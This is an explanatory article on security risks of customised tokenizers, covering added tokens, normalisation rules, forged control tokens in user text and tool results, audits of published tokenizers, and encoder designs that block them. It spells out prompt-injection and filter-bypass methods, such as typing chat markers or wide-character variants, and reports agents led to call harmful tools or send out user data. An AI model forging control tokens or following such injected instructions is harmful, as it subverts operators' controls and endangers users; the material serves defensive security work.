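# Security risks of customised tokenizers: added tokens, normalisation rules and how to review them

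## What a tokenizer does and what customising it changes

A tokenizer consists of software and data files that turn text into numbers for a language model and turn the model's output numbers back into text. The model receives only the numbers. Each number, or token ID, stands for one entry in a vocabulary, which can be a common word, a fragment of a word, a single character, or a marker that exists only to show structure, such as where a user's message begins. Developers can use a model's tokenizer unchanged, but organisations with specialised text sometimes customise it by adding entries to the vocabulary or changing the rules that tidy text before the tokenizer splits it.

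Suppose a hospital's software team runs an openly released model that summarises referral letters. The team adds dosing terms such as "mg/kg" to the vocabulary, along with a marker that opens a block of instructions from the hospital's system. Because referrals often contain odd characters from scanned documents and foreign keyboards, the team also adds a rule that converts variant characters, including the wide ones used in East Asian typography, into plain ones. Both changes work in testing. Then someone types the marker in a referral. The tokenizer matches that string wherever it occurs, so the model receives the same token ID as when the hospital's own software opens an instruction block. The team adds a filter that rejects any referral containing the marker, but the next one spells the marker in wide characters. The filter misses it, and the new rule converts the characters to plain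 ones before the tokenizer looks for the marker, so the model receives the instruction token again.

To see why each change has this effect, one has to know the order in which a tokenizer does its work.

### From text to token IDs and back

Much open-source AI software relies on the *tokenizers* library from Hugging Face, a company that also hosts openly released models. The library's reference page, *Tokenizer*, divides encoding into four stages: a normaliser, a pre-tokenizer, a subword model and a post-processor. The library searches for added tokens, which are entries registered on top of the trained vocabulary, around the normaliser stage. The table follows one sentence through a tokenizer that has a lowercasing normaliser and "mg/kg" as an added token. The IDs are invented.

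| Step | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|
| Raw text | Give 5 MG/KG at noon |
| Search for added tokens, first pass | Give 5 MG/KG at noon (no match) |
| Normaliser | give 5 mg/kg at noon |
| Search for added tokens, second pass | give 5 · **mg/kg** · at noon |
| Pre-tokenizer | give · 5 · **mg/kg** · at · noon |
| Subword model | give · 5 · **mg/kg** · at · no · on |
| Post-processor | (start) · give · 5 · **mg/kg** · at · no · on · (end) |
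| Token IDs | 1, 812, 20, 32000, 287, 64, 96, 2 |

The normaliser rewrites the text. Hugging Face's *Components* lists the usual operations: unifying Unicode variants, lowercasing, removing accents, and replacing one string with another. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, has several ways of writing some characters. Normalisation is optional. Llama's tokenizer does none, according to Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025), so any normalisation rule a team adds is the first ever applied to that model's input.

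The library searches for added tokens twice because each token's `normalized` flag decides whether the library compares it with the raw text or the normalised text. Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* shows that, with a lowercasing normaliser, the added token "yesterday" also matches the input "Yesterday". In the table, the normaliser lowercases "MG/KG", and the second pass then finds the unit. The library matched the hospital's wide-letter marker in the same way.

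Text that matches an added token skips every later step until the post-processor. In a GitHub report, a user of the library described a pre-tokenizer meant to split long numbers into groups of three digits from the right. On its own it split 1234567890 into 1, 234, 567 and 890. But he had also registered the digit groups as added tokens, so the full encoding came out as 123, 456, 789 and 0. The search had matched the number from the left before the pre-tokenizer ran, and the library gave no warning. Other software may order the steps differently. A comment in the source code of an independent implementation, docs.rs' *fastokens 0.2.0*, describes a single search before normalisation, with only the unmatched text going through the ordinary stages. Two programs can therefore load the same file and match different text, so a reviewer has to test the program that will serve the model.

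The pre-tokenizer cuts the remaining text into rough words, commonly at spaces and punctuation, and no ordinary token can extend across a cut. The subword model then breaks each word into vocabulary entries. The best-known method is byte-pair encoding, which learns its vocabulary by joining frequent adjacent pairs. For example, a tiny training text might contain "dose" four times, "dosing" three times and "nose" twice. The most frequent pair is *o* and *s*, which occurs nine times, so the first rule joins them into *os*. The next is *d* and *os*, with seven occurrences, so the second rule makes *dos*. The third rule joins *dos* and *e*, which occur together four times, into *dose*. If training stops there, the tokenizer encodes new text by applying the three rules in order. This turns "dose" into one token, "dosed" into two (*dose* and *d*) and "dosing" into four (*dos*, *i*, *n*, *g*). Real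 vocabularies come from far larger texts, and many start from the 256 possible values of a byte instead of from letters, so they can encode any text.

The post-processor adds any start and end markers the model expects, producing a list of token IDs. The model first looks up each ID in a table of embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that represent vocabulary entries. The IDs replace the original spelling, so if a letter-writer's text and the hospital's software both produce ID 32001, the model looks up the same embedding for both.

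Decoding turns IDs back into text, and it loses information that matters to a security reviewer. It does not undo normalisation. In a worked example from Hugging Face's *The tokenization pipeline*, "Welcome to the Tokenizers library" comes back in lower case. By default, the library also drops special tokens, those whose special flag is on, from decoded text. Two different lists of IDs can also decode to the same string. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the marker that opens a turn in Qwen3, a family of open models. Its twelve characters can reach the model as one reserved ID or as six ordinary subwords, and both decode to the same characters. The request, the served text and the audit log all show the same string in either case, so a reviewer cannot tell from a text-only log which encoding the model received.

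### What the model receives in a conversation

A chat application stores its conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system (the operator's instructions), user, assistant, or tool (the output of a program that the model has called). Because a model cannot take in this list directly, the chat template, a pattern that ships with the tokenizer, joins the messages into one text, with control tokens between them to mark where each message begins and which role it has. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". Two chat models derived from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different control tokens, and either would perform drastically worse with the other's.

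The same guide explains that applications normally end the text with the control tokens that open an assistant message, and the model then writes a reply. Without these tokens, the model may go on writing the user's message, because only the sequence itself records whose turn it is.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) describes the model's input as "one flat sequence" of token IDs. A few reserved IDs, called control tokens, mark the only formal boundary in that sequence between the operator's instructions and untrusted text. Untrusted text is anything an outsider can influence, including user messages, retrieved documents and tool output. Wording and position may also affect how a model treats a passage.

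That boundary is weak because programs usually write the whole conversation, template and messages together, as one string before passing it to the tokenizer. The string doesn't record which characters came from the template. The encoder has to recognise control tokens because the template needs them, so it also recognises them in the body of a message. The result is a forged control token, one that reaches the model because untrusted text spelled it out. Yang and colleagues tested 256 chat tokenizers from among the most downloaded models on a public hub, and every one encoded a control string typed into a user message as the reserved ID.

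Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, describes a different arrangement in its documentation. Its first tokenizer encoded the markers around an instruction as ordinary text, and Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* acknowledges that a user who typed those markers could break the template completely. Later versions encode each message separately and insert the control tokens around it directly as IDs. According to Mistral AI, users cannot type these tokens because they have no text spelling. Even if both designs use the same control tokens, the second is safer because untrusted text never passes through a step that can turn a string into a control token. A team that customises a tokenizer can keep or lose this protection, depending on how its own software assembles the prompt.

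### The comparison with SQL injection

In *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, Willison (2024) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, who warned that tokenizers which parse special tokens in their input create, at worst, vulnerabilities "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. A careless program builds a command by pasting a visitor's text between quotation marks. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the data early, and the database executes the rest as a command. A control token typed into a chat can end the user's message early in the same way.

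The remedy also resembles the one for SQL injection, which database programmers prevent with parameterised queries that send the command and the data separately. A tokenizer should likewise encode the control token as its reserved ID only where the template places it, and encode the same characters in untrusted text as ordinary pieces. Willison demonstrates the difference with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The marker for an assistant turn becomes the single ID 32001 by default, but six ordinary IDs when the programmer turns on an option to split special tokens. He assumed that Hugging Face's function for applying chat templates would handle this correctly, but wanted confirmation. Two years later, Yang and colleagues found that 99.6 percent of the tokenizers they tested still accepted the forged string as a control token when called through that function.

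An earlier incident shows how a control token can affect a model's output once it is in the sequence. In *Little Bobby*, Carlini (2023) describes asking GPT-4 for help with code involving the end-of-document marker. When the model itself produced the marker, it abandoned the task and began to write about obesity. Carlini guessed that the model had learned to treat the marker as the end of one document and the start of an unrelated one. He called this "a new form of command injection" but added that it was not really an exploit.

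The analogy with SQL injection has a limit, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. A database engine separates instructions from data, so a parameterised query can guarantee that the engine never executes the data. A language model, as the article puts it, has only the "next token". A letter that asks the model in plain English to ignore its instructions contains no control token, and the model may still comply. Yang and colleagues accept this, but claim that forged control tokens are the one part of prompt injection that software can rule out completely, because anyone can check whether the encoder can turn a given text into a given ID. A sound tokenizer does not cure prompt injection, but it would be a mistake to leave forged control tokens possible because the rest has no complete fix.

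### Why organisations customise, and which files they change

People most often customise a tokenizer to fit more text into a model, which can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. A vocabulary learned from general text breaks specialist terms into many pieces, as the toy tokenizer did with "dosing", and this leaves less room for content. The toolkit Transformers Domain Adaptation includes a component that learns new terms from a field's own texts so they can be added to an existing tokenizer. Hugging Face's 2025 guide describes a more thorough change, which keeps the design of an existing tokenizer but trains a fresh vocabulary on medical or legal text. That changes what nearly every ID stands for, so it suits a team that is also training a model. A team that wants to keep an existing model usually adds tokens instead.

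Other teams add tokens to mark structure, such as the start of a contract clause, a patient record or a tool result. These markers help a model locate parts of a text, and a single added token takes up less of the input than a string of punctuation. Mistral estimated that its old text markers could take three tokens each, in every conversation turn. Structural markers deserve the closest review because they are meant to determine how the model treats the text around them.

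Teams change normalisation to get cleaner text. Scanned documents and copied web pages contain accents, spacing and letter forms that carry no meaning for the task, and a normaliser makes them uniform. Hugging Face's older guide advises that one should probably retrain the tokenizer from scratch after changing its normalisation. This advice is about quality, since the vocabulary came from text in the old form. A team that adds a rule to a finished tokenizer without retraining it goes against this advice, but may reasonably do so to avoid the cost.

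For a reviewer, all these changes come down to edits in a few files.

- **tokenizer.json** holds the pipeline itself: the normaliser, the pre-tokenizer, the vocabulary and its joining rules, the post-processor, the decoder, and the list of added tokens with their flags.
- **tokenizer_config.json** holds the settings that the surrounding software needs, including which tokenizer class to load and which tokens mark the start and end of text. It often holds the chat template as well, though some models keep that in a separate file.
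- **GGUF files** belong to llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. One file normally packs the vocabulary together with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. llama.cpp's conversion code treats a model "without integrated vocabulary" as a special case.

A GGUF file contains its own copy of the vocabulary, which is easy to overlook. If a team corrects tokenizer.json after someone has converted the model to GGUF, the converted file still has the old vocabulary, and the model runs from that file.

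### Two kinds of attacker and two kinds of harm

The first attacker controls only text. In a strict version from Zhan and colleagues, the attacker writes the content of one tool result and cannot change the system prompt, the user's request, the list of tools or the serving configuration. This attacker cannot choose token IDs directly but can know every control token, because an openly released model comes with its template and vocabulary. Yang and colleagues therefore give no weight to secrecy as a defence. Many of a team's own well-intentioned customisations help this attacker without anyone tampering with the files, because they add to the strings that have a special effect when an outsider types them.

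The second attacker can edit the tokenizer's files, perhaps by publishing an altered copy of a popular model or by gaining access to the storage where a company keeps its own. He can decide which tokens each string becomes and rewrite the template without altering any weights, so he does not need to find a string that the tokenizer mishandles. The defence is to know where the files came from and whether anyone has changed them, because careful encoding of untrusted text does not stop him. Someone who is allowed to submit token IDs directly to the model fits neither description, and no tokenizer setting can restrict him.

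Injection occurs when a model treats untrusted text as an instruction. This may cause an assistant that only writes summaries to produce a false one, or cause an agent, a system that lets the model operate other software, to take an action. Zhan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the agent calls a tool that the attacker named.

Filter bypass occurs when a guard filter misses text it exists to stop because the filter examined one form of the text and the model received another. A guard filter is a rule list or a classifier (a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden) placed before or after the main model. A bypass doesn't require a control token. An attacker can write a forbidden request in unusual characters that the filter does not recognise and the normaliser turns back into plain words. Injection and filter bypass can also combine. The hospital's first letter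 used injection alone, but the second needed a filter bypass to deliver the same injection.

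## Added tokens that user text can produce

The hospital's marker became dangerous because the tokenizer treated it the same way in a stranger's letter as in the hospital's own prompt. The settings that a developer chooses, or leaves at their defaults, when registering a token determine how many spellings trigger it and which safety options apply.

### The settings of an added token

The *tokenizers* library stores a short record for each added token. Hugging Face's current reference page lists five settings for this record. A sixth, `special`, appears in *Added Tokens*, a Hugging Face page for an older release, where it is off by default. Its omission from the current page is unfortunate because `special` determines whether the most common safety option covers the token.

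| Setting | What it does | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `content` | Gives the string to look for | none |
| `single_word` | Prevents a match inside a longer word | off |
| `lstrip` | Takes in any whitespace to the left of the string | off |
| `rstrip` | Takes in any whitespace to the right of the string | off |
| `normalized` | Compares the string with the text after normalisation | on with `add_tokens`, off with `add_special_tokens` |
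| `special` | Declares the token special, so that decoding can drop it and safety options can act on it | off with `add_tokens`, on with `add_special_tokens` |

The `single_word` setting matters mostly for domain tokens that look like words. Hugging Face gives the example of a token "ing", which matches inside "tokenizing" unless the setting is on. If a hospital adds "ASA", an abbreviation for aspirin, and keeps the default, the tokenizer will also match it inside "NASA". Turning the setting on prevents this, but a user can still produce the token deliberately by typing "ASA" with a space on either side.

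With both whitespace settings on, a marker surrounded by blank lines and a marker with no space around it produce the same single ID. Decoding that ID does not restore the blank lines, so a reviewer who compares a decoded prompt with the original letter may see spacing differences unrelated to an attack.

### What a typed marker becomes

Developers register tokens with the `add_tokens` or `add_special_tokens` method, and the library then matches each token as a whole. Suppose the hospital uses the marker `@@order` and a normaliser that lowercases text and converts wide letters to plain ones. The table shows what the model receives when a letter-writer types the marker, using each method's defaults. In the last row, the application has also turned on `split_special_tokens`, which makes the library treat special tokens in the text as ordinary text.

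| What the letter contains | After `add_tokens` | After `add_special_tokens` |
|---|---|---|
| `@@order` | the marker's ID | the marker's ID |
| `@@ORDER` | the marker's ID | ordinary pieces |
| `@@order` in wide letters | the marker's ID | ordinary pieces |
| `@@order`, splitting option on | the marker's ID | ordinary pieces |

A user who types a marker's exact spelling produces the marker, whichever method the developer used to add it, and no setting in the record prevents this. The methods differ on altered spellings and on the splitting option, and `add_special_tokens` is safer on both for a structural marker. The model receives only an ID, so the "special" flag has no effect on how it treats the token, though the method's name may put off a cautious developer who takes "special" to mean "more privileged".

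A developer can also override either default by passing a full record instead of a bare string. A special token with `normalized` turned on would match wide letters too. A reviewer should therefore read the flags in the saved tokenizer.json rather than infer them from the method used to add the token.

According to Hugging Face, calling `add_special_tokens` on a string already in the vocabulary marks the existing entry as special and does not create a new ID. If a team does this to an ordinary word, that word may be missing from the model's replies wherever the software drops special tokens.

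Many teams use these methods through Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training models. According to the library's reference from around release 5.8.1, `add_tokens` still creates non-special tokens by default, and making a token special "mostly changes the normalization behavior". But that choice also determines whether `split_special_tokens` works on the token.

A later call to `add_special_tokens` can also weaken an earlier one. By default, a new list of extra special tokens replaces the old one. The library then flags the earlier tokens as non-special, but keeps them in the vocabulary and still matches them whole. According to Hugging Face, this affects only which tokens decoding skips. If the change also reached the flag that the splitting option uses, the hospital's first marker would lose its protection when someone registered a second. A team can avoid this risk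 by setting `replace_extra_special_tokens` to false, or check for it by encoding the old marker again after each change.

The encoding call also has an argument named `add_special_tokens`, which controls only whether the library adds start and end markers automatically. When it is false, a control token in the text still becomes its reserved ID, although the code may appear to reject special tokens. By default, Transformers keeps special tokens in decoded text and the *tokenizers* library removes them, so a log written with *tokenizers* can omit a forged marker that Transformers would show.

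### The usual fix and its equivalent in tiktoken

The usual advice is to turn on `split_special_tokens`, which is off by default and which Willison demonstrated on Phi-3-mini. If developers turn it on for the whole rendered prompt, the library also splits the template's own markers, and the model loses the structure it needs. Developers have to encode message content with the option on and the template with it off. Hugging Face warns that passing the option changes the tokenizer's internal state, so a server that shares one tokenizer between both steps could apply the wrong setting to one of them.

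OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has the opposite default. Its `encode` function raises an error if the text contains a string on its special-token list. A comment in the source file, *tiktoken / core.py*, gives the reason: special tokens "can be used to trick a model". If the caller sets `allowed_special` to "all", the end-of-text marker in the text becomes the single ID 50256. If the caller leaves `allowed_special` unchanged and passes an empty `disallowed_special`, the same characters become seven ordinary IDs. An application that handles untrusted text can reasonably keep the error to reject such text, or use the ordinary IDs to accept it as plain characters.

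The error also stops harmless text that mentions a marker, such as a help page about chat templates. The error message lists ways to get past it, the first of which is to add the marker to `allowed_special`. This is unsafe for untrusted text, because any copy of the marker in that text is then encoded as a special token. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, uses a better method. It encodes message text with both the allowed and disallowed sets empty, so that any marker becomes plain text, and then adds the start and end markers as token IDs.

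Related functions in the same library may handle special tokens differently. In the version of *tiktoken / core.py* that the package host Gemfury distributes, `encode_to_numpy` returns the IDs as a numerical array. It runs the same check for disallowed strings, but then passes the underlying encoder the complete list of special tokens, whatever the caller allowed. Based on that code, a developer who turns the error off and expects plain text would get the reserved ID. Other releases may differ, so a team has to test the function that its application calls.

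Both libraries' checks cover only tokens marked as special. The tiktoken check looks for the strings that the developer supplied as special tokens when creating the encoding, and Hugging Face's `split_special_tokens` option acts only on tokens whose special flag is on. Hugging Face's library also allows added tokens without the flag. It matches these whole, as it does special tokens, but `split_special_tokens` ignores them without raising an error.

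Many model developers leave the flag off the markers around tool calls, tool results and reasoning. Neither of the audits below gives a reason, but a plausible one is that the software around a model has to find the tool call in the model's reply, and a decoder that drops special tokens would delete the markers. The template for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models Yang and colleagues tested, emits eight control tokens, six of which lack the flag.

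### Two audits of published tokenizers

Two groups measured this gap in September 2026. Yang and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation repositories on a public hub. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running the repository's own code, leaving 256. To find each model's control tokens, they rendered sample conversations and recorded which added-token IDs the template produced. They then put the control strings into a user message alone, inside a sentence, padded, repeated, between line breaks and in altered Unicode forms, and checked whether the tokenizer produced any of those IDs.

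All 256 models failed this test with `split_special_tokens` off, and 56.6 percent still failed with it on. That is close to the 56.2 percent of models that have at least one control token without the special flag. With the option on, the control tokens that user text could still produce were most often the markers that open and close tool calls, tool responses and reasoning. In an agent, much of the untrusted text arrives in tool responses.

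The failure rate varied widely by developer. The option failed on 84.7 percent of the 59 Qwen models, 81.8 percent of Nvidia's 11, 72.2 percent of DeepSeek's 18 and 20 percent of Microsoft's 10. It failed on none of the 16 models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. Some of these groups are small, but the cause of the zeros is clear from the files. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, all four control tokens carry the flag.

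That protection does not extend to tokens a customer adds. If a hospital starts from Llama, whose markers are all protected, and registers `@@order` with `add_tokens`, the new marker is unprotected. Both audits examined models as their publishers released them, so a good result for a base model is weak evidence that a customised copy is safe.

Zhan and colleagues went down the same kind of download ranking until they had 400 chat models with templates and tokenizers that loaded without custom code. They encoded each added token's string with the option off and on, and noted the tokens whose strings became a single ID both times. They sorted these tokens by role, since developers spell the same marker in different ways, and kept those used for tool calls, tool responses or reasoning. They counted a token only if its ID appeared in the rendered prompt when a message contained its string and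 was absent otherwise. They treated models whose tokenizers behaved identically as one configuration, which gave 67 configurations among the 400 models.

In 33 of the 67 configurations, the option did not cover at least one such tool marker. These configurations accounted for 255 of the 400 models, or 64 percent. The number of exposed markers ranged from 1 to 19, with a median of 4. DeepSeek-V3.1 had 13, GLM-4.5 had 10, and Qwen3 and Seed-OSS-36B had 6 each, while Llama-3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models had none. Four models also left a role marker, such as system or user, exposed. Zhan and colleagues confirmed the problem in vLLM 0.11.0, a widely used program for running models. All six chat and tool markers they tried were converted to reserved IDs, in both user messages and tool results.

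The shares of 56.6 and 64 percent differ partly because the samples differ. Yang and colleagues started with 400 repositories and discarded over a third, while Zhan and colleagues kept going until they had 400 usable ones, so their sample probably extends further down the ranking. The two groups also counted different tokens. Yang and colleagues started from any control tokens that a template emits, while Zhan and colleagues looked only at tool and reasoning markers and excluded cases where the template would have written the marker anyway. Zhan and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because an extra copy of an excluded marker inside a tool result still creates a boundary that the template did not place there. Neither group breaks down the gap, so it is unknown how much each difference contributes.

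In Zhan and colleagues' results, the share of models affected (64 percent) is higher than the share of configurations (49 percent) because the affected configurations are more widely copied. Each serves almost eight models on average, against about four for the rest. Publishers reuse tokenizers, as when GLM-4.6 shipped with GLM-4.5's configuration unchanged. The share of models, which both audits put above half, estimates how likely a popular model is to have the problem, while the share of configurations estimates how often developers get the design wrong. Both audits skipped tokenizers that need custom code, so neither figure covers those.

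### Encoders that cannot produce a control token

Turning the flag on for every marker would close the gap the audits found, but the team would still rely on someone setting it correctly each time. A more reliable approach is to give untrusted text an encoder that cannot produce control tokens. Yang and colleagues formally define this design as safe if *E(t)* ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t* an attacker could write, where *E* is the function that encodes message text and *C* is the set of control-token IDs. A standard tokenizer fails this condition when *t* is the spelling of a control token.

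The proposed solution, nameless tokenization, keeps each control token's ID and embedding but removes its spelling, so no text can produce it. It works in four steps.

1. The software copies the tokenizer, empties the copy's table of added tokens, removes the post-processor so that it does not insert start and end markers mid-prompt, and reloads the result. This copy is the content encoder.
2. It renders the chat template with a placeholder where each message belongs. Every control string in the rendered text now comes from the template, since there is no message text in it yet.
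3. It cuts the rendered text at those control strings and writes their IDs directly into the output.
4. It puts the messages back and passes each stretch of text between two control tokens to the content encoder as one piece.

When the hospital's template opens an instruction block with `@@order`, the third step writes that marker's ID. The content encoder has no entry for `@@order`, so it breaks the marker into ordinary tokens when it appears in a letter. It does the same with wide characters and any other spelling, so nobody has to list the variants. In Yang and colleagues' test, none of the 16,415 altered markers became a control token.

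The fourth step keeps the rest of the prompt unchanged. Templates often place ordinary words, such as the role name, directly before a message. A standard tokenizer encodes those words and the message together, and splitting them at the boundary could produce slightly different tokens. Nameless tokenization also encodes them together, so it gave the same IDs as the standard method on every attack-free test prompt for all five models tested.

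Zhan and colleagues' source-aware encoder uses the same idea but divides the prompt by who wrote it. It encodes trusted and untrusted parts separately, using for the untrusted parts a copy of the tokenizer that doesn't search for added tokens but keeps the same pre-tokenizer and joining rules. The application has to label which parts are untrusted, and tokens can no longer form across the boundary between parts. In 120 cases each on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, encoding the parts separately made prompts without split markers at most one token longer than encoding the whole prompt at once. Both constructions cover markers with the special flag off and require no change to the model.

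For a customised tokenizer, both methods have a drawback that the papers do not discuss. Emptying the table removes "mg/kg" along with `@@order`, so units written in letters are split into several pieces again. The team loses the token savings it added them for, and a model trained on the added tokens now receives units in a different form from the one used in that training. A team could keep harmless domain tokens in the copy's table and remove only the ones that mark structure. The guarantee would hold as long as no kept token marks structure, but neither paper tests this variant, and someone would again have to maintain a list.

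Neither construction removes the normaliser. Yang and colleagues call their method lossless because every character of a message reaches the model unchanged, but that can only hold if the tokenizer doesn't rewrite the text. The hospital's lowercasing rule would still apply to letters, but it could not turn them into control tokens. These encoders also don't help where other software rebuilds the prompt outside the renderer. The model may still act on a forged marker that reaches it as ordinary pieces, as the attack success rates in the next section show.

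### When control tokens lie inside the base vocabulary

Emptying the table is enough only if every control token's ID lies outside the trained vocabulary, where the joining rules can't produce it. Zhan and colleagues found that this held for every configuration they served, but not for Kimi-K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because five of its tool markers have IDs inside the trained vocabulary.

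For such cases they built a constrained variant of the source-aware encoder. It considers every way of covering the text with vocabulary entries, rules out any that uses a forbidden ID, and picks the one with the fewest tokens. The toy vocabulary of the previous section had single letters plus *os*, *dos* and *dose*. If *dose* were a control token, the encoder would rule it out and return *dos* and *e*. The encoder can always cover the text, because a vocabulary built on bytes includes all 256 single bytes. On Kimi-K2 the variant excluded all five IDs, and decoding returned the original text exactly.

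Encoding text with the fewest possible tokens can give a different result from applying joining rules in order, even for ordinary text. If a tokenizer's rules make *ab* first, then *bc*, then *bcd*, byte-pair encoding turns "abcd" into *ab*, *c* and *d*, whereas the shortest covering is *a* and *bcd*. Zhan and colleagues checked whether harmless text keeps its token IDs on three other models, but not on Kimi-K2. A team that needs the fewest-token variant would have to compare the two encodings on its own documents.

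### Two shortcuts that fail silently

Zhan and colleagues describe two easier attempts at the same protection that only appear to work. One is to turn on `split_special_tokens` and assume it covers every marker. The option leaves unflagged markers whole and raises no error. The start-of-turn marker usually carries the flag, so a developer who tests only with that marker will see it split correctly and conclude that the tool markers split too.

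The other is to skip the search for added tokens by calling the subword model directly. This stops user text from producing control tokens, but it also skips the normaliser and the pre-tokenizer. In many tokenizers, the pre-tokenizer rewrites each byte as a stand-in character, and the joining rules work on those stand-ins. Without that step, the subword model drops leading spaces, discards accents stored as separate characters, and returns nothing for emoji. Control strings contain only ASCII characters (basic Latin letters and symbols), so a test that uses only those strings passes without revealing the problem. In the hospital's case, the damage would first appear in patients' names.

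### What deleting or rewriting markers costs

Many applications use a simpler defence and clean the text before tokenizing it. Yang and colleagues compared three ways to do this. Stripping deletes any control string in a message, masking replaces it with a placeholder, and escaping swaps its characters for wide look-alikes. All three methods need a list of strings to look for, and they change what the user wrote.

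The delimiter fidelity probe is a 200-item test that measures the damage. Each item gives the model a block of text that contains some of the model's own control strings, like a log file with a chat transcript pasted in. The model has to copy the block exactly, name the first control string, count the control strings, or replace each one with "REDACTED". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five models.

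| Treatment of the message | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 20.0 | 6.4 | 0.8 | 8.5 |
| Stripping | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Masking | 0.0 | 9.2 | 32.8 | 50.0 | 23.0 |
| Escaping | 0.0 | 9.2 | 39.6 | 47.6 | 24.1 |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 41.6 | 59.9 |

The undefended score is low because, with the standard tokenizer, a model copying a control string produces the control token itself, which ends its turn. So an application with no defence handles such text badly, and stripping makes the results worse. Masking and escaping help with counting and redacting, where the model doesn't need the marker's spelling. Both beat nameless tokenization on redaction, perhaps because masking already does most of the redacting. Nameless tokenization scores much higher on copying and naming, but still leaves about 40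 percent of all items wrong. Some of those errors probably have little to do with tokenization, since models often miscount.

Yang and colleagues note that the blocks are synthetic, so the probe cannot show how often real users send such text. A company that builds developer tools will receive it constantly, in bug reports, source code and documentation. The hospital will hardly ever receive it, so the loss of content is a weak argument against stripping there. A stronger argument is that the team must keep the list complete as it adds markers. Deleting a marker can also join the text on either side into another marker, so stripping has to repeat until nothing changes.

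Escaping a marker with wide characters can fail in a customised tokenizer, because a normaliser like the hospital's converts them back into plain ones. If the team registered `@@order` with `add_tokens`, the tokenizer would undo the escape and then match the marker.

The better encoders barely reduce accuracy on ordinary text. Across 296 items covering sentiment classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another, the five models averaged 89.1 percent accuracy with the standard tokenizer and 88.9 percent with nameless tokenization. Four of the five scored the same under every treatment. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to GPT-OSS-20B, which does not give exactly repeatable answers when it processes requests in batches.

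Zhan and colleagues tested their source-aware encoder on 545 tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks such as banking and travel booking, and 17 tool responses from InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through tool results. With the attacks switched off, the encoder changed no tokens on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1 or GLM-4.5. They then ran 57 AgentDojo tasks three times each. Agents completed 69.0 percent with the encoder and 64.9 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. A test of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 13.6 points, so the unchanged tokens are better evidence that the encoder is harmless than the completion rates are. The encoder does change text that quotes control strings, which it splits into more pieces by design. The attack text in their experiments, which contained four markers, grew by 15 to 17 tokens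 on Qwen3 and by 31 to 33 on Llama-3.1.

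## What an attacker gains from a forged control token

A safe encoder, which splits forged control markers, should stop most attacks if the model is responding to the reserved ID, but most will still succeed if it is responding to text that looks like the start of a new turn. Two groups measured these effects in September 2026 and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

### How much a forged template helps

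Copying the chat template makes an injected instruction far more likely to work. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) hid an attacker's instruction in the output of a tool that an agent had called, either as plain text or wrapped in the model's own template so that it seemed to come from the system and the user. The template raised the average attack success rate across six open models from 15.13 to 45.90 percent on InjecAgent and from 5.18 to 32.05 percent on AgentDojo. The agents also completed fewer of their users' tasks. On AgentDojo, Qwen3-235B completed 80.7 percent with no attack, 50.9 percent with the plain-text injection and 28.3 percent with the template version.

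The benefit to the attacker varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain-text injection but followed the template version 57.3 percent of the time, while Grok-2's rate rose only from 16.5 to 17.7 percent. Chang and colleagues attribute Grok-2's result to its template, which separates roles with little more than a light divider. Models also responded mainly to their own format. GLM-4.5 followed fewer than 1 percent of injections written in any of six other models' templates.

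These results don't show whether the models recognised the text or the IDs, because a different template changes both. Chang and colleagues also rewrote the template in look-alike Unicode characters. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 54.8 to 17.5 percent for Qwen3-235B and from 51.4 to 0.3 percent for GPT-oss-120b, the same rates as the plain-text attack. This test has the same problem, because the look-alikes removed the original characters as well as the reserved IDs.

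### The same characters as different tokens

Zhan and colleagues separated the two by giving models token IDs instead of text, so the same string could reach a model in either encoding. In each test case, a tool result contains a forged block that ends the tool's message, opens a system message with the attacker's instruction, and then reopens a user message. They compared four versions of each case.

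| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Reserved | The forged markers as reserved IDs, which is what a default tokenizer produces |
| Split | The same characters, with each marker as ordinary subwords |
| Matched | The markers as reserved IDs, with some ordinary words nearby cut into extra pieces |
| Plain | The same instruction with role labels in ordinary words and no markers |

Matched is there because splitting a marker does two things. It removes the reserved ID, and it makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, which might change a model's behaviour on its own. The Matched prompt is exactly as long as the Split prompt and decodes to the same characters, so the only difference that matters is whether the markers keep their IDs. The identity gap is the difference between their attack success rates (ASR):

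Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split)

In InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, where the injected instruction calls a harmful tool, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 97.8 percent of Matched cases and 39.7 percent of Split cases. Zhan and colleagues report the difference as 58.2 percentage points, calculated before rounding. In a sample of 400 cases, the reserved IDs added about 233 successes.

They ran each model three to five times on the same 400 cases of each attack type. Because identical runs can give different answers, they accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run. In the data-stealing cases, the instruction is to send the user's data to the attacker. All figures below are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

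| Model | Attack | Matched | Split | Plain | Identity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 97.8 | 39.7 | 51.6 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data stealing | 99.2 | 49.1 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
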